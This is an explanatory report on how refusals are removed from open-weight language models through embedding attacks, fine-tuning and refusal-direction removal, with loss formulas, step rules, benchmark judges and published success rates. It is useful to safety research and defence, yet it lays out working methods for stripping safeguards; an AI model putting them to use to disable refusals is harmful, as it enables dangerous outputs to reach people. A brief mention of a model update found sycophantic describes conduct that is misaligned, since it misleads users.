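# Removing Refusals from Open-Weight Language Models: What Embedding Attacks and Fine-Tuning Cost, What Access They Need and What Defences Follow

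## What are refusals in an open-weight model, and what counts as removing them?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Before release, developers train most such models to decline requests that the models classify as harmful, such as a request for help with a burglary. Researchers call this behaviour refusal, and anyone who has the parameters can train it out or get round it. Three techniques recur in the research. An embedding attack leaves the parameters unchanged and optimises artificial inputs until the model complies. A fine-tuning attack continues the model's training on new examples. Direction removal, also known as abliteration, deletes the one internal direction that carries most of the refusal signal. The techniques differ in cost, in the access they need and in what the attacker ends up with. Comparing them requires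 some knowledge of how a model turns a request into an answer.

### From a request to an answer

A language model operates on numbers, so software first splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table. The table holds an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers), for every token in the model's vocabulary. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model used in much of the research on refusals, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and each embedding has 4,096 numbers.

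The embeddings pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B). Each layer mixes information between positions in the text and adds a correction to the vector at every position. The vectors passed between layers are the model's activations, and they change with every request. The weights are the trained parameters, about eight billion numbers in this model, and they stay fixed from one request to the next. They include the embedding table and the numbers that determine what each layer does to its input.

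After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. For a request x, an answer y and weights θ, the model computes p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t), the probability of the answer's t-th token given the request and all the answer tokens before it.

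When a model refuses a harmful request, most of the probability at the start of its answer falls on tokens that begin an apology or a phrase such as "I cannot". *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports how likely five models were to open an answer with a refusal. The probability was between 0.52 and 0.92 in the safety-trained versions and between 0.03 and 0.07 after fine-tuning on harmful material.

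One run of the calculation from input to output is a forward pass. Training adds a formula, the loss, that measures how far the model's probabilities are from a wanted answer. For fine-tuning on a fixed answer it is

loss = − Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

which is small when the model gives every token of that answer a high probability. A backward pass then works back through the layers and computes the gradient, which records for each weight how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Moving every weight a small step against its gradient makes the wanted answer more likely, and training repeats the step many times. The same backward pass can produce a gradient for the input vectors while the weights stay frozen. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run both passes, whereas the customer of a closed model normally gets text back and nothing else.

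### How training teaches refusal

A model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model has little tendency to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models, Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. A judge model rated 68.6% of Llama's answers and 85.4% of Gemma's as harmful, compared with 0% and 2.1% for the safety-trained versions.

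Developers produce that difference after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on harmful requests paired with written refusals, computing the loss above only on the response tokens. Preference training usually follows. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the model for the kind of answers people prefer, while direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

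The amount of refusal data can be modest. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a safety mix for the Swiss model Apertus-8B in which 91,642 refusal examples made up 4.2% of the supervised training signal. Preference training added only 1,758 pairs on harmful requests, because the fine-tuned model hardly ever complied with such requests and so produced few bad answers to pair with good ones. The mix also contained 25,103 short harmless requests with proper answers, because the model also has to learn when not to refuse. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned only on about 700 harmful prompts with refusals passed safety tests made of harmful prompts but were unusable in practice, because they refused harmless requests too.

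Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer to a harmful request. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is safety-trained, began 96.1% of its responses to harmful instructions with one of two stock refusal phrases. Qi and colleagues then forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with a phrase of this sort. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, because it had already learned in pretraining how refusals continue. They also compared the two models' token probabilities along the text of harmful answers, and found a large difference over the first few tokens and a small one afterwards. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the rate at which safety-trained models continued it rose from near zero to over 50%.

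Qi and colleagues trace this shallowness to the training examples. People who write example refusals do not write ones that begin to comply and then stop, and a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the partly harmful answers that reinforcement learning could penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) looks for the cause in token-by-token generation, where each new token has to fit what came before, whether that was a refusal or the start of a harmful answer. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three models of eight to nine billion parameters and found that the method changed how the model computes a refusal, so findings about the internal workings of one model's refusals may not apply to another's. None of the three methods produced refusals that were at once spread over many components,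 harmless to general capability and correctable by small edits.

When a model refuses to answer a question, the knowledge behind the answer mostly stays in its weights. Ordinary refusal training does not try to delete it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo state-of-the-art methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous biology. An attack on refusals cannot uncover material that the developer kept out of pretraining.

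### Removing a refusal and adding an ability

OpenAI's tests of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, show why refusal needs to be separated from lack of capability. The release version scored 0.0 on one set of free-response biology questions because it refused to answer, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), so the score doesn't measure what the model could have written.

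Wallace and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training an attacker might do. Anti-refusal training makes the model comply with requests it used to decline. They did this by rewarding compliance, which brought refusals close to 0% and left scores on a science benchmark intact. Capability training tries to make the model better at biology or hacking than it was on release. For this, they assumed an adversary with technical expertise, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Embedding attacks, direction removal and most fine-tuning attacks in the literature belong with anti-refusal training because they give the attacker access to capabilities the model already has.

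Removing refusals is sometimes hard to distinguish from adding capability. When OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss on biology, its scores rose partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. In an embedding attack, an input optimised for a single question may produce a particular answer whether or not the weights contain the knowledge. Che and colleagues therefore fitted their attacks to work on any prompt, so that a correct answer would have to come from the model.

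A successful attack must also keep the model useful, since a model that has lost most of its capabilities is not much of a threat, even though it may agree to everything. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers 21 open-weight models, counts a model as successfully tampered with only if it complies with more unsafe requests and largely keeps its general capabilities. When the researchers searched for the fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with the highest harmfulness score and set no other limit, the model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test dropped from 59% to 18%.

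### The attacker's position

Developers of closed models filter requests and answers, check who their customers are, and monitor for misuse. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has their own copy, and Casper and colleagues observe that users can easily disable any filter shipped with it and that nobody can monitor the copies centrally. Developers also can't take back a release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluation found it sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm, but it can't do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which had over three million downloads a month. These limits apply to models that trail the best closed ones by months, and people have already published thousands of versions with the safeguards trained away.

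The attacker can access every part of the calculation described above: the text, the embeddings, the activations and the weights. Che and colleagues call changes to activations or weights tampering, and tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives them. They argue that testing a model with prompts alone gives only a lower bound on its worst behaviour. Hossain and colleagues therefore assume full access and report the most damage that any attack setting achieved in their searches.

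Attempts are also unlimited. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is about 60%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested repeated attempts on Llama-2-7B, using 50 harmful requests in their original wording and no attack. When asked each request once, the model produced no successes under any of three judges. When asked each request 100 times at ordinary sampling settings, it produced at least one success for half of the requests under the strictest judge reported for that test. Some of the responses were incoherent, picking the best of 100 magnifies a judge's mistakes, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Even so, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

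### Counting successes

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answers. This rate depends on how many attempts are counted. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes between the average over several attempts, a rate that counts a request as broken if any attempt works, and a rate that pools several variants of an attack. The last two are cumulative success rates, which suit an attacker who can keep trying. They are always at least as high as the average, so a cumulative rate for one attack isn't comparable with a single-attempt rate for another.

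The attack success rate depends even more on the judge, meaning whatever decides whether an answer counts as a success. A rate reported without naming the judge is close to meaningless. Early studies searched the output for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran an attack that translates requests into little-used languages. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases by phrase matching, but in 2.7% when a language model applied stricter written criteria. On one model, many of the answers counted as successes had only translated the request back into English. Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded less often on Claude Haiku than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge (24% against 40%), but more often under a ChatGPT judge (64% against 36%).

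Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* as an attempt at a common standard. They assembled 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them purely textual, across areas such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment. They also fixed the output length, after finding that length alone could shift success rates by up to 30% under phrase matching, and tested candidate judges on difficult cases, such as an answer that starts with a refusal and then complies. HarmBench gives a yes or no on one answer per test case, generated without randomness, so it doesn't measure the quality of a harmful answer or the effect of asking again.

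StrongREJECT grades quality. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote or collected 313 forbidden prompts and had a language model rate each answer on whether it refused and, from 1 to 5, on how specific and how convincing it was. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. Compared with human labels on 1,361 answers, phrase matching overrated attacks by 0.484 on average on this scale, while StrongREJECT was off by 0.012 and HarmBench's classifier by 0.013.

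The judge may not have the expertise to notice when a convincing answer is wrong. The prompts are also ones that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a high score shows that the model complies and is competent on common knowledge, but not whether it could help with anything rare and dangerous. An average score of 0.5 may mean that every answer was mediocre, or that half were perfect and half were refusals.

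### Checking that the model still works

Utility, meaning how well the model still does ordinary tasks, needs a separate test, often MMLU-Pro. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) contains 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Most have ten options, so blind guessing earns about 10%, not far below Qwen3-8B's 18%. Hossain and colleagues use a sample of 560 of these questions and, in their main results, discard any attack that lowers the score by more than a tenth of its original value. They justify using one test by reporting that when MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, four other benchmarks, for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions, also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But the limit only works if a model with a steady MMLU-Pro score has also kept its other skills, which this statistic does not establish.

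MMLU-Pro also consists of harmless questions, and an attacked model could do well on those and badly on the ones it used to refuse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to test this without judging dangerous text. They trained models to refuse mathematics or biology questions with known answers, attacked those refusals and marked the results. The tax is the fraction of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

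tax = (accuracy before − accuracy of the answers obtained) / accuracy before

Some attacks that rewrite the prompt reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92% even though the model answered, while fine-tuning the refusals away reduced it only slightly. Across models from 8 to 405 billion parameters, the larger ones fared no better. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports, by contrast, that in newer and stronger systems the loss shrinks substantially as capability grows, and that one attack causes almost none. The later result is the better guide to current models, and it gives less reason to expect poor answers from a model whose safeguards have been broken.

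## How does an embedding attack get past refusals?

The layers of a language model process embeddings, which are vectors, rather than words. People who run a model on their own hardware can therefore feed the first layer any vectors they like, including ones that match no token. An embedding attack uses vectors chosen to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) sets out the version that several later studies have re-run. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the same access for protection, adjusting a prompt's vectors until a moderation system rates the model's output as less harmful.

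### Optimising the input

The attacker freezes the weights and adds a few extra vectors after the embeddings of the request. The attacker also writes a target, the opening of a compliant answer, which accepts the request but contains none of the harmful material. An optimiser adjusts the extra vectors until the model is likely to begin its answer with the target, and the model then writes the rest itself.

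The loss to be lowered is

L(v) = − Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | e ‖ v, y_<t)

Here e stands for the embeddings of the request, v for the extra vectors, and ‖ for joining the two end to end. The sum runs over the target's m tokens, y_1 to y_m, and θ is the weights, as before. Fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss, but the attack changes v and keeps θ fixed. Suppose the target has ten tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.9. The loss is then about 1.05, and random sampling would produce the whole target about 35% of the time. Software that always picks the most likely token would produce it every time, because each target token is more likely than any alternative.

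A backward pass gives the gradient of this loss with respect to v, and the optimiser takes a step:

v_(k+1) = v_k − α · sign(∇L(v_k))

The subscript k counts the steps, ∇L(v_k) is the gradient at step k, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only whether each entry in the gradient is positive or negative. If three entries are 0.002, −5 and 0.3, the three corresponding numbers in v move by −α, +α and −α, so one large entry can't dominate the step. Schwinn and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient descent, a version scaled by the gradient's length, and one with momentum, and found signed steps the most stable. They set no limit on how far the vectors may move. Attacks on image classifiers usually keep the change too small for a person to notice, but people attacking their own copy of a model don't need to hide the change.

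The attack comes in two forms. For the i-th request, with its own target, call the loss L_i. An individual attack fits separate vectors to each request:

minimise L_i(v_i) over v_i

A universal attack fits one set of vectors to N requests at once, by lowering their average loss:

minimise (1/N) Σ_i L_i(v) over v

Universal vectors can't depend on the details of any single request, so they have to push the model towards compliance in general. The attacker can then reuse them on requests they weren't optimised on, whereas an individual attack requires new vectors for each request.

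An embedding attack has to find only a small number of values. Twenty extra vectors for Llama-2-7B, at 4,096 numbers each, come to 81,920 values, or about one for every 85,000 of the model's roughly seven billion weights. A step of the attack does not take 85,000 times less computation than a step of fine-tuning, because the gradient still has to pass back through the whole model to reach the input. The attack may need even fewer than 81,920 values. In an earlier preprint, Schwinn and colleagues reported individual attacks with a single extra vector, and the lowest cumulative success rate was 99.4%, on the Vicuna model. In that version they counted successes by phrase matching, which tends to overcount them.

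### Why a few opening tokens can carry the answer

The target covers only the start of the answer, but the attacker wants the rest. The method relies on safety training being shallow, as Qi and colleagues found. Once the answer has a compliant opening, little stops the model from continuing.

Newer tests measure the effect of supplying a compliant opening without optimised vectors. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 49.6% in a test on five models with openings of 5 to 25 tokens. The effect varies a good deal between models. In *Sockpuppetting* (2026), the best single opening worked on 77% of 520 harmful requests for a Llama model and on 23% for a Gemma model.

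The extra vectors can do more than a typed opening because they remain in the input while the model writes, so they influence every later token. The loss doesn't directly cover those later tokens, but Schwinn and colleagues found that when a universal attack on Llama-2 reached a lower loss on the opening, more of the answers that followed were toxic. An attack can also overfit to the opening. In the preprint, they explain that they left the request's own embeddings unchanged because changing them risked such overfitting and worse text.

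To score an attack, Schwinn and colleagues gave the model the request, the optimised vectors and the target opening, and had it generate 100 tokens from there. All their reported success rates therefore measure the combined effect of the vectors and the supplied opening. On a model like the Llama in *Sockpuppetting*, the supplied opening might account for much of the success.

### Searching vectors and searching words

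Before 2024, most optimised attacks searched for words. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to the request and searches for replacement tokens that make a compliant opening more likely. Its objective is almost the same as that of an embedding attack, but the search is much harder.

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, as in Llama-3-8B, there are about 10^102 possible strings of 20 tokens, too many for any optimiser to try. Gradients are a poor guide among them, because a gradient predicts how the loss responds to a very small change in a vector, while swapping one token for another is a large jump. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising swaps. It then has to run the model on the shortlisted strings to see which ones lower the loss, and repeat the procedure many times. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt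 and colleagues, 2025) describes the word-level search as a combinatorial problem for this reason.

In an embedding attack, the optimiser can make the small change that the gradient describes, and it can change all the vectors in the same step. Every string of tokens is also a string of vectors, so the best vectors must achieve a loss at least as low as the best tokens do. They may do far better, because almost all of the embedding space lies between the tokens.

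This advantage disappears when the attacker converts the vectors back into text. Schwinn and colleagues replaced each optimised vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary and found that the resulting strings did not work as attacks, so the method cannot be used directly on a service that accepts only text. It can be used indirectly, by having an attacked model write attacks in words. They fitted universal vectors to Llama-2, then asked the attacked model to write 200 such attacks for each request in a set it had not seen. This succeeded for 43.6% of requests, while the unattacked model generally declined to write the attacks. Allowing 200 attempts per request raises the success rate, which is still well below what the vectors achieve directly.

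### What the attack achieved in 2024

Schwinn and colleagues tested individual attacks on HarmBench's standard harmful requests and scored the answers with HarmBench's own judge. They checked the model's answer at 20 points during the optimisation and counted a request as broken if any answer was harmful. The cumulative success rate was 100% on every model they tried, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B, two models with a defence called circuit breaking, and Llama-3-70B, which has roughly ten times as many weights as the others.

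On Llama-2-7B, the best of three automated word-level attacks, including GCG, reached 34.5%. A fourth word-level method matched the embedding attack's 100% on three models, but it requires a handwritten template for each model. The comparison may favour the embedding attack, since the paper describes the 20 checks only for its own method. Repeated checking can raise the success rate. In the preprint, individual attacks on Llama-2 succeeded for 68.5% of requests when the researchers scored only the first answer that opened with the target, and for 100% when they counted any answer generated during the attack.

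The difference in time is too large for scoring rules to explain. Embedding attacks took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds per request on average, while GCG took about 22 minutes, roughly 1,100 times as long. The other word-level methods took between 3.5 and 37 minutes. Individual embedding attacks needed nine steps on average to produce a compliant opening, and 1.2 seconds fits a run of about that length, so it is probably the time to a first success, and the full run with all 20 checks would have taken considerably longer.

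Later measurements also show embedding attacks taking seconds per request and text-based attacks taking minutes. In tests on 33 open models, Beyer and colleagues needed about 5 seconds per request for a batched embedding attack on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Six text-based attacks, which together tried 727 prompts per request, took 1,731 seconds. Word-level search has become faster since GCG, but an improved version still took about 730 seconds per request on average in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026).

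### Were the answers any good?

An optimised vector doesn't correspond to any word, so a model might not produce sensible text when given several of them. Schwinn and colleagues checked this in two ways, but neither check was conclusive.

They first measured perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log q(y_t | y_<t))

T is the number of tokens in the text and q is the probability that the scoring model gives to each one. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as choosing among ten equally likely ones. Garbled text has high perplexity. Answers under attack had lower perplexity than ordinary answers on all the models compared, with the largest drop on Mistral, so the attack doesn't typically produce garbled text. Low perplexity doesn't establish quality, however, because repetitive text is also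 easy to predict. Schwinn and colleagues noticed that some starting values for the vectors led a model to repeat one character over and over, and such output would also have low perplexity.

The second check used a classifier that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Under attack, Llama-2 and Mistral gave significantly more toxic answers, but Vicuna showed no significant difference. The toxicity score is an imperfect measure of harm because the classifier responds to explicit language and, as the preprint acknowledges, often misses subtler cases. Calm, accurate instructions for a crime could score close to zero.

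Neither check measures whether an answer is true. Schwinn and colleagues say they did not test correctness and don't know whether optimising for an agreeable opening makes a model invent more. They ran one experiment with checkable answers, on a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books, and the attack restored most of the original accuracy. That is some evidence that attacked models can still retrieve facts, but the answers were only a few words long. It is little evidence that the models can give correct long technical instructions, in which one wrong step can make the rest useless.

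Later work gives more reason to doubt success rates measured by phrase matching. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) re-ran the 2024 attack on four models and compared phrase matching with a stricter rule, which counted an answer as a success only if two recent language models both judged it harmful. Across two sets of requests, 33% of the attack's outputs contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe by both judges. The gap was widest on Llama-3.2-3B with HarmBench requests, where the success rate was 92% by phrase matching and 17% by the judges.

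Li and colleagues read answers from several kinds of attack on which the two measures disagreed. Phrase matching wrongly counted some answers as successful attacks. Some of these repeated a short sequence for hundreds of tokens, others turned the request into a screenplay, and one promised bomb-making instructions but listed flour, water, salt and baking powder. Phrase matching also missed successful attacks when a model gave harmful instructions but added a warning that they were illegal, which happened in 15% of the outputs from the 2024 attack.

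### Newer results

The 100% success rate from 2024 has not held up as a general figure. Li and colleagues measured rates between 17% and 49% for the same attack under the two-judge rule. Llama-2-7B allows the closest comparison, because both teams attacked it with requests from HarmBench. The rate was 100% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. However, the teams did not use exactly the same requests, and Li and colleagues scored one final answer per request, while the 2024 team took the best of 20. The supplied opening may also have contributed to the difference. Llama-2's weights are the same, so the lower rate does not mean that the model became safer.

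The attack succeeded less often on the two newer models in the study, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B (17% to 24%), than on the two older ones. It had a higher success rate than a version of GCG on three of the four models, but a slightly lower one on Llama-3.2-3B, so using vectors instead of words improves speed more reliably than it improves success rate.

Dubey and colleagues obtained higher numbers on six models, using 100 harmful requests. They ran each request 20 times and counted it as broken if any run gave a harmful answer, even a partial one. A language model did the judging, and the researchers read every answer that it marked as unsafe. Their results also include what happens with no attack at all:

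| Model | No attack | Improved word-level attack | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 44% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 78% | 95% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 65% | 75% |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 77% | 88% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 95% | 70% |

The embedding attack's average success rate is 81%, but this is a poor measure of its effect because it includes SmolLM3 and Mistral, which answered nearly everything without an attack and so had few refusals to remove. On Mistral the attack made harmful answers rarer, presumably because the added vectors degraded some of the output. The first three rows are more informative. In these, the attack raised success by 50 to 82 percentage points, though Llama-3.1-8B still gave no harmful answer to 42 of the 100 requests in 20 runs each.

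Hossain and colleagues graded the quality of answers with the StrongREJECT score. They found that the embedding attack raised harmfulness only mildly on models of seven to eight billion parameters, compared with attacks that change the weights.

These lower figures describe one design, and better ones exist. Li and colleagues built an attack that adds no vectors and instead adjusts the embeddings of the request itself, the very thing that Schwinn and colleagues had avoided. To keep the request intact, they add a penalty to the loss:

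L(E) + λ‖E − E₀‖²

E₀ holds the original embeddings of the prompt, E holds the adjusted ones, and λ sets how strongly the penalty keeps E close to E₀. The adjusted vectors stayed so close to the originals that converting each one to its nearest token returned exactly the original text. Most answers stayed on topic. Under the two-judge rule, this attack succeeded on 72% to 79% of one set of requests and on 38% to 50% of HarmBench's, ahead of the 2024 attack on all four models. Part of the lead comes from retrying failed requests with altered targets, for up to four rounds in all, while the other attacks had one. Measured by phrase matching, the extra rounds raised the success rate by between 11 and 38 percentage points.

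An embedding attack may not need optimisation. Dubey and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of each request and retried with fresh noise each time, without computing gradients. All 100 requests eventually produced a harmful answer on each of the six models. Most needed only a few tries, though the slowest took 160. Repetition alone can't explain this, since Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 8% of requests in 20 tries without noise and to all of them within 16 tries with it. The noise also produced many useless answers, so someone has to sort through the output.

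The perfect score partly reflects which requests are in the test set. The examples that Dubey and colleagues list as broken by noise alone include requests for a schizophrenia treatment plan and for a program that recommends investments. A model that answers these breaks the benchmark's rules, but the answers are not dangerous in the way a working weapon design would be. Both 2026 studies tested only models with nine billion parameters or fewer, so the main evidence about larger models is the 2024 run on Llama-3-70B.

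## How do changes to the weights remove refusals?

A change to the weights lasts, so the altered model complies with requests typed as ordinary text, whereas an embedding attack works only while the attacker keeps feeding the optimised vectors to the model. Fine-tuning produces the change through training, while direction removal calculates it from the model's activations.

### What fine-tuning changes

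A fine-tuning attack can use the same loss and procedure as the developer's supervised refusal training. The attacker only has to replace the refusals in the training examples with compliant answers.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, LoRA computes

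h = Wx + BAx

and trains only A and B, which are long and thin. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A the reverse. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in W. Training starts with B set to zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. QLoRA works the same way but also stores the frozen W at lower precision to save memory.

LoRA fine-tuning freezes the original weights, but this does not protect refusals. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on two models that accept both images and text, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The LoRA versions complied with more harmful requests, although the training data were identical and the helpfulness scores similar. The paper suggests that LoRA learns more readily from a small amount of data, which here included some harmful examples.

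### Why a few examples are enough

Training a model to stop refusing takes little data, usually much less than teaching it new facts, because the model can already write the answers and only has to learn to start them.

The loss concentrates training on the start of the answer. The model gives every possible token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. For the token it is being trained to produce, the gradient on the score has size 1 − p, where p is that token's current probability. Suppose a safety-trained model gives the first token of a compliant answer a probability of 0.01, but gives each later token 0.8 once the answer is under way. The gradient then has size 0.99 for the first token and 0.2 for each later one. The later tokens need little correction because pretraining already taught the model how such answers continue.

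Training on ten requests can affect thousands of others, probably because refusals of very different requests depend on shared internal signals. The experiments on direction removal support the idea that these signals are shared. Weakening one for a few requests would therefore weaken it for the rest.

### From ten examples to jailbreak-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Both models lost most of their refusals, including refusals of requests unlike those in the training set, when tested on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories with GPT-4 as the judge. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough and cost less than $0.20. An attacker doesn't need harmful answers to train on. In a second experiment, ten examples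 that contained nothing toxic but taught the models to put obedience first also made both models follow almost any harmful instruction.

In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, showed that the attack also worked on a model ten times larger. They used QLoRA on a single GPU. On 783 harmful requests in seven categories, the original 70B model refused 744 and the fine-tuned one refused 5. They also tried 103 requests about copyright, which their training data did not cover. Including these gave a refusal rate of 1.9%, which implies that the fine-tuned model refused about 12 of the 103. It therefore complied on a new subject too, though slightly less consistently. These figures don't measure the quality of the answers.

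Later work looked for more effective training examples. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) added jailbreak text, wording used to talk a model out of refusing, to each harmful training request and then to the test requests. In effect, the training makes the model more susceptible to one particular jailbreak. On GPT-4o, fine-tuning on plain harmful examples produced a StrongREJECT score of about 0.35. Adding an innocuous instruction about style to the requests raised the score to 0.7 or more. The most effective wordings exploited the conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse, and they brought every model tested close to the maximum score.

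The jailbreak wording has to be present during training for the full effect. When Murphy and colleagues trained on plain harmful examples and added the jailbreak only at test time, they got part of the gain. Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts on the model before fine-tuning also tended to work better in training, though the researchers caution that they had few data points. They don't know why the method works so well.

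Most of these experiments used closed models whose developers screen training data, so the researchers diluted the harmful examples with harmless ones. People with their own copy of the weights face no such screening. On two Gemini models, training only on harmful data produced a more harmful model than training on the diluted mix, by about 50 percentage points on the older model and 10 to 20 on the newer one. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, jailbreak-tuning had its largest advantage at intermediate amounts of training. Every version of the attack did little with very little training and reached about the same high score with a lot of it. For an attacker with open weights, jailbreak-tuning therefore mainly saves data and training time. Murphy and colleagues report almost complete removal of refusals with as few as ten harmful examples among thousands of harmless ones.

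### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose can also damage its refusals. In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on widely used collections of harmless instructions and answers. Both became more willing to comply with harmful requests, though less so than after a deliberate attack. Qi and colleagues give the example of a developer who builds a tutoring chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original safety training and never checks whether it still works.

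They suggest two causes. The first is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier training when they learn something new. The fine-tuning loss covers only the examples in the new dataset, so if none of them is a refusal, nothing in the loss preserves refusals. The second is a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Every response in an instruction dataset starts by complying, and training on thousands of them makes the model more likely to start that way in general.

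Fine-tuning data that seem harmless can contain harmful samples. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* describes such samples in the data used to train a popular vision-language model. When the researchers removed them and retrained, the model recovered only part of its safety, so contamination explains only some of the loss. The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning nearly disappeared, which is consistent with LoRA having learned more from the harmful samples.

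More recent tests found a smaller effect. When Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on harmless data alone, the models became more harmful only to a limited extent, however long or hard they were trained. Their standard harmless data trained the models to continue passages from books, whereas the 2023 datasets trained models to follow instructions, which may explain some of the difference. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, but how much depends on the data and the model, so a developer can't predict the loss without testing the fine-tuned version.

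### Deleting a direction

Direction removal requires no training examples with answers. It is based on a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* examined 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction in the space of activations that controlled refusal. Erasing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The second result shows that the direction can cause refusals and is not merely correlated with them.

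The direction comes from a difference of means. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the activations at a chosen layer and position, and averages each set:

d = mean(harmful activations) − mean(harmless activations)

Dividing d by its length gives r, a vector of length 1 that points the same way. The component of an activation x along r is the dot product x · r, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Removing the direction means subtracting that component:

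x′ = x − (x · r) r

This operation is a projection. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, the average activation might be (5, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). If a new harmful request has the activation (4, 7), its component along r is 4 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 8, and subtracting 8r, or (4.8, 6.4), leaves (−0.8, 0.6). A harmless request with the activation (3, 0) has a component of 1.8, and the same subtraction leaves (1.92, −1.44).

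Before the projection, a later layer could separate the two requests by their components along r, which were 8 and 1.8. The projection sets both components to 0 and leaves the components at right angles to r unchanged, at 1 and −2.4. The toy model loses one of its two dimensions, but Llama-3-8B would lose one of 4,096, which is why the edit can leave most other behaviour intact.

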